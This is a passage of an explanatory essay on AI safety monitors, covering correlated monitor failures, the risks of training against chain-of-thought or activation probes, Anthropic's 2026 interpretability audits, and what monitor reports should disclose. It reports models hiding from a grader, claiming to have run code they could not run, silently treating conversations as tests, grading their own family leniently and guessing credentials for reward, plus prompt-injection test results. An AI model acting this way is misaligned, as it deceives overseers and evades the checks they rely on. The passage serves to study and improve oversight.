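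Monitors' failures can also become correlated during training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* distinguishes monitors that have the same blind spots from monitors that degrade together when training acts on one of them. The table covers only shared blind spots because it assumes that the surviving cases do not change. Degrading together is harder to predict, and the only way to measure it is to train against one monitor and check the others. Wong and colleagues did this with language-model judges and found that three held-out judges lost almost as much accuracy on hacks as the judge used in training.

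To get monitors whose errors differ, McGrath suggests dividing the tools by how much computation they need. A monitor used in training must need little, because it runs constantly, but a test before release happens once and can use slow, computationally heavy tools such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length. He acknowledges that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how networks represent things, so they could all fail on a model that came to violate it. He places his hopes in tools flexible enough to read many forms of representation.

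Chains of thought are poor training targets for the same reason. Developers who train on probes can hold back others fitted on different data or at different layers, but if training removes some reasoning from the written text, no monitor that reads only that text can find it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* concludes that training on probes is safer than training on chains of thought. It notes that this conclusion depends on how strongly the two kinds of monitor are correlated, which its author's group is still studying.

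Keeping a monitor out of training also takes discipline. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. A company could make the same mistake with an internal monitor, and it would be harder to notice because people don't routinely read activations.

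Developers who detect a problem can respond without penalizing the reading. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists several ways, such as repairing the training task that rewarded the behaviour, or describing the fault in general terms and teaching the model a principle that covers it. Anthropic used the first approach with Claude Mythos 5.1. Some of its computer-use tasks had rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, so it checked every task in that group and removed the faulty ones from future training runs. Such a repair puts less pressure on the monitor than a penalty would, because it removes the reason for the behaviour. But each repair still uses some of the monitor's information, so a developer who makes hundreds of them in response to one monitor has partly trained against it.

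### Anthropic's audits in 2026

Anthropic used internal readings to audit several of its models in 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February, describes experiments with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and other tools. Nanda, writing the same month, considered the company's use of interpretability experimental and thought nothing important depended on it yet.

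Later audits of models' internal readings showed things that were missing from the models' text. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that internal readings from one training episode indicated that Claude Mythos Preview was working out how to keep a grader from detecting its actions, but its written reasoning did not mention this. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user's benefit while its activations represented them as transgressive. If these interpretations are right, internal readings are already useful for testing, and training on them could make them less so. But the interpretations are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what a model represents.

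Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that, except where marked, none of the evaluations in its alignment assessment use the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenarios as training. This is close to a rule about held-out tests, but a company could follow it while training on one kind of internal reading and auditing with another, so it doesn't rule out correlated errors between the two.

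In the audit of internals, a Claude model examined transcripts using a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activations at one token into a description in words. In one transcript, Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and told the user which version had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The autoencoder's description of the activations at that point was "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic found several such patterns, including signs that the model took a conversation to be a test without saying so, and judged that none indicated significant misalignment.

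The audit's design limits how much reassurance this provides. Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts, so the audit could explain suspicious behaviour but was poorly suited to finding deception that looked innocent from outside. All the activations also came from an early version of the model, and training continued afterwards.

The investigator is a Claude model, which is another possible source of correlated errors. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticised an earlier assessment on these grounds, arguing that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic measured one small part of the problem, favouritism, and found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad transcripts more leniently when told that Claude had written them, by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. That bias is tiny, but it is little evidence about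 whether the two models overlook the same things.

### What a report on a monitor should disclose

A monitor's accuracy means little unless the reader knows what has happened to the system since it was measured. A report should therefore begin with the optimization pressure on the system. It should state whether the monitor's score entered the loss or the reward, whether it helped to choose training data, tasks or versions of the model, and how many times the developers consulted it and then changed something. It should include accidental uses as well as planned ones, and cover any other monitor that reads similar information, since training on one can make the other less reliable.

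The report should next give the results before and after training, measured on the final system's activations and at the threshold people will use. It should include both error rates, the number of bad cases behind them, and the source of their labels. A comparison with a model trained the same way but without the monitor would show how much of any decline is ordinary drift.

If the monitor has lost accuracy, results at each of Fel and colleagues' five levels, from the original probe to another model reading the text, help developers locate the loss. The levels are just as useful when nothing seems wrong. If the original probe no longer detects deception but a new probe or a model reading the text still does, the developers have evidence of evasion. For any held-out monitor, developers should report both its overall miss rate and its miss rate on the bad cases that the training monitor misses.

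Finally, a report should include tests by people who are trying to make the monitor fail, and state how many attempts they had. The Anthropic card warns that fixed collections of known attacks can create a false sense of security, and its own results show how much it matters which figure is reported. Its test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

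| Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Without prompt-injection probes | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| With prompt-injection probes | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but an attacker who could keep trying still got through in nearly every scenario. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and real attackers risk detection with each attempt. The successful attacks also came through an older model, which handles suspicious requests redirected by another safeguard. The 12.8% is the relevant figure for an attacker with one attempt, but the 36 scenarios out of 40 are a better guide for a process that can search, as training can.
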